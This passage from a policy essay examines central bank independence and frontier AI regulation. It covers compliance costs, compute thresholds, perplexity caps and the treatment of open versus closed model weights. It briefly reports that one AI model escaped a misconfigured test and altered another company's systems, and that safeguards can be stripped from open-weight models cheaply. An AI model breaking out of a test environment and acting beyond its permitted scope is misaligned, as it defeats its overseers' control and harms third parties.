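The model may also make politicians look worse than they are. The incumbent's supporters expect to stay in the winning coalition while the incumbent remains in office, but in practice majorities change. If a different voter received nothing in each of three terms, everyone would receive 45 + 45 + 0 units, or 30 a term on average, the same as under the fair official. Courts can also protect minorities from the majority. And because the politician in the model has only one task, no other policy can compensate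 the third voter. *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2008), a sequel that adds more tasks, finds politicians preferable where compensating losers is important, and officials preferable where vested interests have a lot at stake.

The calculation doesn't account for consent, so the fair official's score of 5.5 against the politician's 4.5 won't change the mind of someone who believes that citizens have a right to choose who taxes them. The model is a bigger problem for someone who supports step 1 because they expect elected politicians to treat losers better. A politician who needs only a majority has a good reason to treat the remaining voters worse.

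### Central banks as a counterexample

Tucker wants central banks to stay independent, but Dietsch objects that the fifth condition, applied strictly, would rule this out. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, businesses invest less and some people lose their jobs. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, central banks also created money to buy bonds on a huge scale. This policy, called quantitative easing, raised the prices of bonds and other assets, which mostly belong to richer people. Van 't Klooster cites Bank of England estimates that it made the poorest tenth of British households about £3,000 wealthier, while the wealthiest gained £350,000 on average. These figures show that a central bank can shift the distribution of wealth by more than many tax changes do, though not that the rich gained more in percentage terms, since any rise in asset prices gives the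 most money to the people who own the most.

Lucas (2019) argues in *Some Heretical Thoughts on Central Bank Independence* that governments could in principle use taxes and payments to reproduce the economic effects of most monetary policies. If so, it is hard to see why elected officials must decide on taxes and payments but not on monetary policy.

Tucker can reply that his condition is about choices, and that a policy may have distributional effects without leaving officials a choice about them. Van 't Klooster also reads the condition this way, so that if officials face a big distributional trade-off, their legal mandate should tell them how to resolve it. Tucker also proposes that a central bank that buys companies' bonds should spread its purchases over as many industries as possible and use a formula to pick them. It should consult elected politicians before using its powers in a way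 that the public and legislators never imagined, which he thinks the European Central Bank failed to do.

This reply works well if the mandate is precise. But a target of 2 per cent inflation doesn't specify how quickly to return to it after prices jump. Returning within a year might put many people out of work, while taking three years would put fewer out of work but prolong the losses of people with savings in cash. Van 't Klooster doubts that any mandate could settle such questions in advance, and frequent revisions would defeat the purpose of independence. A formula doesn't remove the choice either. If it copies the existing bond market, it helps the companies that already borrow there, so the people who adopt it are making a distributive choice. Van 't Klooster reports that the European Central Bank's purchases of company bonds strongly favoured industries with high carbon emissions.

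Elected politicians are sometimes happy to leave these choices to the central bank. Tucker imagines a finance minister who agrees, after a severe economic shock, that the government should spend more while the central bank cuts interest rates. The minister's advisers list the colleagues, donors and newspapers who would object, and point out that if the government does nothing, the central bank will have to do more, because the law requires it to try. The minister does nothing. Tucker uses the example to explain why governments relied so heavily on central banks in the decade before 2022. It also shows that a legislature with the right to decide may not use it.

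In a 2018 book with François Claveau and Clément Fontan, Dietsch argues that central banks should take some responsibility for inequality when they choose policies, and coordinate with the officials in charge of taxes and spending to limit it. Lucas would leave more of the response to inequality to politicians. She wants central banks to measure and publish the distributional effects of their policies, so that elected officials can offset those effects or restrict the banks' options.

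The political philosopher Josep Ferret Mas argues that a central bank's independence is a matter of degree. In his view, a government can leave the bank free to set interest rates and still forbid certain kinds of bond purchases or have a parliamentary committee review them. He would also add social goals to the bank's mandate, such as protecting people from unemployment and severe deprivation. Once the bank had secured that minimum, the government could let it concentrate on efficiency or require it to pursue more of the government's other aims.

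Ferret Mas thinks officials can sometimes leave distributional effects to another part of government. If an agency requires farmers to give cows more space, milk will cost more, but another part of government can deal with the effect on poor families. He is more worried about quantitative easing because the government may be unable to compensate for its effects through taxes and spending. On this view, an effect that politicians can't offset is a stronger reason to limit an agency's independence than a larger one that they can easily offset.

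His proposal has a drawback that Tucker's work helps to explain. Tucker borrows from Alesina and Tabellini the idea that officials work for esteem, and concludes that they should have as few responsibilities as possible. A central banker who can become famous for fighting inequality or climate change may not care much about the shame of missing an inflation target. If a mandate has several goals and the legislature does not rank them, the bank also has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Adding social goals could therefore give unelected officials more distributive choices, even though the purpose was to bring those choices under democratic control.

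## Established AI companies and new entrants

According to step 2 of the argument against delegation, another workable version of frontier AI rules would put the burden on different people. One way to check this is to compare incumbents, which already sell leading models, with entrants, which are trying to join or catch up with them. Even a rule worded identically for both groups can burden one far more than the other.

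### Fixed costs

Many safety duties cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A developer has to write a safety plan, hire people who can test a model for biological and cyber risks, and perhaps pay an auditor. The cost depends more on how complicated the model is than on the number of customers.

Suppose these duties cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $50 million, which is a larger share than many businesses keep as profit.

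The incidence of a cost is who ultimately bears it, which may not be the company that pays the bill. A cost that doesn't vary with sales gives the large company no reason to change its prices. If $20 a month was the most profitable subscription price before the rule, it still is afterwards, so shareholders absorb the $10 million. Customers may pay more later if the cost keeps competitors out and lets the large company raise its prices. But a duty to screen every request for misuse makes each request more expensive to serve, and companies of any size will pass some of that cost on to customers.

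Revenue can be a poor yardstick for an AI start-up, which may spend investors' money for years before it earns much. The cost of a duty can also be compared with the cost of training. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the US states' threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. The $10 million duty therefore adds about 7 per cent to the cost of the larger run and about 70 per cent to the cost of the smaller one, so a low compute threshold covers companies for which a fixed cost matters a lot.

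### Delay and the risk of refusal

Requiring a licence delays the release of a new model, which can hurt an entrant more than an incumbent. Suppose an entrant has $60 million in the bank, spends $10 million a month and has just finished its only model. It would run out of money by the end of a six-month review, before it could sell anything. An incumbent would also have to wait, but it could keep selling last year's model in the meantime, including to customers the entrant might have won.

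Waiting is also expensive when products go out of date quickly. If a developer finishes a model that could earn $20 million a month, and a better one replaces it a year later, a three-month review costs the developer $60 million, a quarter of what the model would have earned.

Officials may also refuse to approve a finished model. Suppose a model costs $140 million to train and will bring in $200 million if they approve it. The developer makes $60 million if approval is certain, but its expected profit falls to $20 million (0.8 × 200 − 140) if the chance of approval is 80 per cent. A large company with five such models has about a one-in-3,000 chance of having all five refused, if the decisions are independent. An entrant with one model has a one-in-five chance of losing its whole investment, so its investors will want a higher return.

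Medical devices offer some evidence on how regulation affects established companies and new entrants. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied how long the US Food and Drug Administration took to approve high-risk devices. The first company to bring out a new type of device waited about 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than the first company to follow it. Uncertainty about what an application should contain was a better explanation for the gap than technical novelty, which didn't seem to account for it. Followers could learn from the pioneer's experience. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers.

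The finding applies only partly to AI, where the pioneers are mostly large. An entrant that copied an incumbent's approach might get through a licensing system faster and more cheaply than the incumbent had. An entrant with a new kind of model would itself be the pioneer, and would have less money to keep it going while it waited for a license.

The laws now in force avoid most of this because no developer needs approval. Illinois comes closest in form to requiring it. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state from January 2027 without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as names, addresses and major owners, and the text sets no safety test for accepting it. The penalty for not filing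 is $1,000 a day.

### An exemption and its edge

Legislatures can exempt small companies. For example, they could apply the $10 million duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Annual revenue | Cost without the exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | 0 |
| $500 million | $10 million (2%) | 0 |
| $501 million | $10 million (2%) | $10 million (2%) |
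| $10 billion | $10 million (0.1%) | $10 million (0.1%) |

The burden, as a share of revenue, is now heaviest for companies just above the $500 million threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $500 million to $501 million takes on a duty that costs $10 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $50 million of extra revenue to cover that cost, so it would make more profit at $500 million than anywhere between there and $550 million. Economists call this kind of jump a notch. A company near a notch has a reason to delay signing a contract until January, or to sell part of its business, to stay below the threshold.

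The effect of a revenue threshold depends on how fast a company is growing. A company that triples its revenue every year gets from $500 million to $550 million in about a month and would be foolish to slow down. One growing by 5 per cent a year would need almost two years, and might prefer to stay small. A legislature could make the threshold less abrupt by phasing duties in as revenue rises, though some duties, such as audits, are hard to impose in part.

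### Whom the laws cover

The EU's AI Act has no revenue exemption for general-purpose models. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the Act waives some of these duties for open-source models below the top tier. Developers in the top tier, for models with "systemic risk", must also test their models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also assign models below the threshold to the top tier, for example because of their capabilities or number of users.

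A start-up that crosses the threshold has the same basic duties as Google. The Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply, which may reduce the cost. The maximum fine is tougher on small companies, because it is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or 3 per cent, while one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30 per cent. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the offence, so a small developer would rarely face the full amount, though the law allows it.

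The three American state laws each define two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a start-up controlled by a big company can't use the exemption for smaller developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

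| | EU top tier | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Safety framework | Under the code of practice | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
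| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In Illinois, the engrossed text puts inexpensive duties on all frontier developers and more demanding ones on large developers. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and let employees raise concerns without retaliation. Only large developers have to write and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, report every three months on risks from models they use internally, run an anonymous channel for complaints and hire the auditor. The main fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that misses a deadline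 for reporting an incident breaks the law but doesn't face those fines.

Large developers must also each pay a "pro rata share" of what the state spends on administering the law, but the law doesn't specify what the share is proportional to. Suppose the state spends $6 million and there are six large developers, five with revenue of $20 billion each and one with $600 million. The smallest would pay $1 million if the bill were split equally, but about $36,000 if it were split by revenue.

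New York's law was much less like California's when the legislature passed it in 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls their scope "largely identical". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, also think the agreement between the states matters more than the remaining differences. This agreement reduces costs, because a developer that can send roughly the same safety framework to three states pays most of the fixed cost once instead of three times. Illinois would go further and accept compliance with any future federal standard that requires audits and that its officials judge equivalent.

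### Capable models below the threshold

All of this assumes that compute identifies the right models. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, that was reasonable when the EU drafted the AI Act, because more compute for pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text) reliably meant a more capable model. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways, and they also get more capability from the same amount of compute.

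In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He thought better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points to a clarification that the figure includes later training as well as pretraining. The Illinois definition counts both, so these models don't meet it, although they could easily exceed the EU's lower threshold.

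Anthropic may still be a large frontier developer. A commenter on the post notes that "most" doesn't rule out its biggest models having used more than 10^26 operations, and training one such model is enough to qualify. But the duty to publish a report with each release applies only to models above the threshold, so even a developer that the law covers can release a very capable model without having to publish one.

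Entrants benefit more from this over time, because a given level of ability needs less compute each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A follower two years behind the leaders could then match today's best models without reaching either threshold. It would save money on compliance, but the public would lose whatever protection the rules give against a model of that ability.

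Growing budgets have the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. If that is right, a rule meant for a few leading companies would eventually cover many others. Kaplan says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Claude models used, so forecasts based on public estimates may be too high.

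A threshold could instead rise with the largest training runs. If a rule covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Companies that fell far enough behind the leaders would be released from the duties. But entrants would find it harder to plan, because they would need to know the size of their rivals' training runs, which are often kept secret. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends compute as a first filter, recommends that regulators update the number as technology and markets change and use other measures alongside it. Each update would change which companies have the duties, no matter who makes it.

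### Evidence from the EU's privacy law

Frontier AI rules are too new for there to be good evidence of how they affect competition. California's law has been in force for eleven months, and so few companies train frontier models that a statistical comparison might never be possible. Economists do have evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

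Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology suppliers they used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors in the EU, and they were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Concentration, measured by adding up the squares of the suppliers' relative shares, rose by 17 per cent, mostly because of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

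Investors also seem to have pulled back. In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American trend, the EU had 17.6 per cent fewer deals in a typical week after the law took effect, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. The comparison assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together, and it covers only the first few months. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

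*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effects. They used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the loss of new apps would eventually cut users' benefits by about a third. The GDPR affected the whole store at once, so the study relies heavily on comparing the store before and after, and other changes at Google could explain some of the departures.

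Together these studies make it likely that broad compliance duties can hurt small companies and help large ones, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence about rules that exempt small companies. The GDPR applied to almost any business, large or small, that handled Europeans' personal data, and it restricted the use of data that many of them needed to make money. The state AI laws put their expensive duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and don't limit the data a model can be trained on. The AI Act is closer to the GDPR because it has no revenue threshold, but its top tier still starts with a training run that costs millions.

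The website study suggests one way an exemption could fail. Website owners chose suppliers partly to limit their own legal risk. A bank buying an AI model might do the same and prefer a developer with a published framework and a clean audit. An exempt start-up could then lose the sale, or pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

The cost of complying with frontier rules may also be far below $10 million. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models in 2025 to estimate the hours needed to comply with a version of New York's bill. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, which is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 1.1 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. Estimates from language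 models are rough at best, and these don't cover Illinois's audit. But even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be small compared with the cost of a $140 million training run.

### A limit that binds the leaders

Duties of this kind let a developer build as capable a model as it can afford, whereas a cap on capability restricts the leading developers first. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a cap in November 2026, suggesting in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on "common limits" and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone (Pachocki, 2026).

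The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

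Suppose the leading developer's model has a perplexity of 0.70, a follower's has 0.76, and both improve by 0.06 a year (lower is better). Without a cap, the follower stays a year behind. With a cap at 0.70, the leader has to stop and the follower catches up after a year. A developer couldn't avoid the cap by using compute more efficiently, because perplexity measures the result of training, not its inputs. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at METR, a group that tests AI models, as saying that this makes perplexity a better basis for slowing AI down than compute alone.

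The follower's gain could be smaller than this suggests. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the leader could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. When the cap rose, it could put a year's worth of discoveries into one model and jump ahead again. They still support the proposal, because a delay has value even if faster progress follows, but they would also like to limit research on pretraining algorithms. If someone leaked or stole the unused discoveries, followers would benefit instead.

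The leader could also keep improving its models after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that this later training could produce a superhuman AI researcher from current pretrained models. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Companies that are good at reinforcement learning would then lose least from the cap.

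Even the unit of measurement could favour one company over another. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Two models with a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage predict it equally well. But if one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Measuring the loss per character of a shared text would fix this particular problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a test fairly easily.

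A cap also keeps a new entrant, even one with a much better idea, from overtaking the incumbents, because all of them must stop at the same limit. If getting past that limit then required expensive safety research, the richest companies might get past it first.

### Whether exemptions help entrants

Supporters of size-based rules can argue that the rules help entrants as well as protecting them from harm. Incumbents pay for safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, and the laws make them publish much of the result. An entrant can read a rival's framework and copy the parts that work. From 2029 Illinois will also publish a yearly summary of safety incidents, so small developers can learn from other companies' accidents. By the time an entrant reaches $500 million in revenue, it may be able to hire experienced auditors, while the first companies had to help work out how to do the audits.

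Exemption gives a new entrant only a slight direct cost advantage. A duty that costs an incumbent 0.1 per cent of its revenue won't make the incumbent raise prices or leave the market, so the exempt entrant faces almost the same competition as it would with no rule. The exemption mainly keeps the rule from harming the entrant. It could give the entrant a real lead only if the duties slowed the incumbent, for example by delaying a release until testers finished their work.

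The exemption reduces safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A new company could raise $2 billion from investors and train a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had any sales. Under the three state laws, it would have to report incidents but wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. New York's original bill would have treated it as a large developer, because the test was whether a company had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, which lets well-funded newcomers delay meeting the full requirements until they have enough sales. The revenue test also covers a company that has just trained its first frontier model on a modest budget, if it has large sales from another business.

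## Developers that release model weights and those that do not

The same rule can burden two companies very differently, even if they have the same revenue and training budget, when one sells access to its model and the other publishes the weights. Meta is trying both approaches. It released Muse Spark 1.1 only as a service, but in August 2026 it announced a plan to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, as Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). If Meta finds a dangerous fault in a closed model, it can fix the copy on its servers, and every customer gets the fix. With an open model, it can publish a corrected file, but anyone can keep the old one.

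### The same duties under closed and open release

| Duty | Closed developer | Open developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can meet it | Can meet it at higher cost |
| Report serious incidents | Can meet it from its own records | Can meet it only for incidents it hears about |
| Monitor how people use the model | Can meet it | Can't meet it, so the duty bans release |
| Shut the model down on order | Can meet it | Can stop distributing it, but a duty to disable every copy bans release |
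| Pay for harm from modified versions | Can limit the cost by controlling changes | Open-ended liability comes close to a ban |

An open developer can run all the tests a closed developer can, but it has more to test. A closed developer's customers use its model with filters that the developer controls. Someone who downloads the weights can skip the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. To know what it is releasing, an open developer has to strip the safeguards from its own model and test the result.

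The effect of a testing duty on developers that release model weights depends on what a model must do to pass. If it only has to refuse dangerous requests as released, these developers can pass. If it must stay harmless after any retraining, a very capable model might never pass, and the duty would become a ban on releasing its weights.

Incident reports are harder for an open developer because it has no record of what people do with the copies they download. It may learn of an attack from the news weeks later, without the details a regulator wants. The European Commission also counts serious security breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's weights. This part of reporting is easier for an open developer because its weights are already public. California's law likewise requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but not released ones.

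Developers that release model weights would have trouble meeting a duty to monitor use, because they can't see what people who have the weights ask the model. They could check people's identities before the download, and the Commission's guidelines allow this for open-source models if the checks are reasonable and don't discriminate unfairly. But anyone who passes the check could give the file to others. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, "destroying the core of open access".

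A developer that keeps its model weights private can cut off access when a government requires it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. This hurt American customers too, but it ended foreign access. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have taken down its own copy but not those that others had downloaded.

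The wording of a shutdown duty decides whether open release is legal. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), and the European Commission can already ask a developer to recall a model. A developer that has released its weights could obey either order by withdrawing them and telling hosting companies to do the same, unless the order required it to disable every copy. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided this problem because its requirement that developers be able to shut down a model covered only the copies they controlled.

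Liability can have the same effect as a ban on open models without mentioning them. Suppose people make 10,000 modified versions of an open model, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. If the law makes the original developer pay for all the harm, its expected liability is $100 million, for versions it never saw and earned nothing from. A closed developer that lets customers retrain a model on its servers can inspect each job, refuse some and charge for the risk. Making the modifier pay instead would keep open release viable, but the modifier may be anonymous or have no money, in which case the victims bear the cost.

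The EU normally makes those who modify a model responsible only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Stripping safeguards takes far less. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. At $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21, roughly a thousandth of the threshold. The Commission justifies this threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This suggests that a top-tier developer should anticipate smaller modifications, including stripped safeguards, in its own risk assessment.

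### What the EU waives for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models below the top tier from three duties. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission reasons that published weights and design details already make a model fairly transparent, but reveal little about its training data.

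To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. It may sell optional support or a premium version. It loses the exemption if it charges companies above a certain size, offers the model only on its own website with advertisements, or collects users' personal data for anything other than security. The licence may forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and objective. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so models released under them would probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

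All three exemptions end when a model enters the systemic-risk tier, and its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model. The Act therefore waives some paperwork for smaller open models but offers no exemption in the tier where testing and reducing risk cost an open developer the most.

An efficient design can keep a large model below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026, the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open model that has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion at a time. Engineers usually apply the compute formula to the parameters in use. If Reflection trained Beam on 15 trillion tokens, the training run took about 6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

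A developer can also bar anyone from distributing or using its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, and the company must meet a provider's duties. A small business could therefore be responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the EU's high-risk rules but did not suspend any of these duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also keeps a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than the models inside them. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

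### How American rules treat open models

The three state laws have no separate tier for open models, and an open developer can meet all of their main duties. None of the laws requires it to monitor or switch off downloaded copies. An open developer may take months to discover an incident, so it makes little practical difference whether a state then gives it 72 hours or 15 days to report.

The revenue test probably helps open developers more than closed ones, because a company that gives its model away earns less from it and may stay below the $500 million threshold for longer. Meta, however, is far above the threshold because of its advertising business.

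The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, partly because the chip maker Nvidia and a start-up lobby, the Little Tech Association, campaigned for them, according to MacCarthy's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). If so, only developers of closed models face the delay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that even a 30-day review sets developers back when "the field is moving so quickly", according to Quartz (2026).

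MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants developers that release model weights to face the same review as those that do not. Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a badly configured test and altered another company's systems, and he sees no reason to examine its successor less carefully just because Meta plans to release the weights. The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by retraining them or by using their answers to train a copy.

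That is true, but a closed developer can watch for both and cut off the customer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the defences it announced in October 2026 reduced the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. An open developer has no equivalent defence. MacCarthy's case for testing is stronger than his comparison, because a regulator can learn what a model can do whether or not its safeguards will last.

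### Who gains and loses downstream

The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the performance gap at about 15 per cent, an estimate that predates the releases of summer and autumn 2026. The gap may be smaller in computer hacking. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, so its finding calls for some caution, but the US standards institute NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open model so far for cyber work.

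Nobody has a reliable count of how many companies use open models. The committees found that Chinese ones were widely used across the American economy, but a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese open models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

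Companies that use open models save money and can adapt the models to their own needs. Suppose a start-up processes 5 billion tokens a month. It would pay $25,000 to a closed developer that charges $5 per million tokens, or $2,500 to a company that hosts an open model and charges 50 cents. A rule that removed open models from the market would cost this start-up an extra $270,000 a year, most of which would go to a closed developer. Researchers would also lose the chance to examine a model's weights directly, because few closed developers allow it.

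Users abroad depend on open models even more. Another article in Just Security observes that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They can adapt an open model to a local language. The article predicts that if the United States stopped its developers from publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, so the rule would harm American open developers without slowing China.

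Chip makers gain too, because companies that run their own models need hardware. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI.

The people most exposed to misuse often don't use the model at all. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. The banks' customers bore that risk without saving any money from cheap AI.

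### The debate over Chinese open models

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign companies, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on Axios reporting. The debate intensified in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that is good at coding. Officials then considered security warnings and limits on government purchasing, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of financial sanctions. Officials objected partly because, they alleged, Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and trained their own models on those answers.

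In a Financial Times interview published on 28 July, Zuckerberg said that banning advanced Chinese models would not be "an effective solution" and that American companies should find out what was holding them back (AsiaOne, *Meta's Zuckerberg warns against curbs on Chinese AI models*, 2026). He also implicitly criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for seeking limits on powerful models, which he thought would leave power in too few hands, according to Constantin (*Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later he repeated the argument in a 6,500-word essay, published the day Meta released a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop.

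Zuckerberg argued against a ban on Chinese model weights, although it would remove some of Meta's strongest competitors in open models. Meta also has a commercial reason to oppose a ban, because a government that restricts Chinese weights may later restrict American ones. Zuckerberg wanted help for American open developers too, including with access to training data. According to Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

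The two House committees published the opposing case on 20 November. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees also pointed out that Chinese developers were losing money with state support, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. The comparison works better for future models than for current ones. A company that has downloaded a model's weights could lose access to the next version, but it can keep using the weights it has whatever Beijing decides, for the same reason that a regulator can't recall them.

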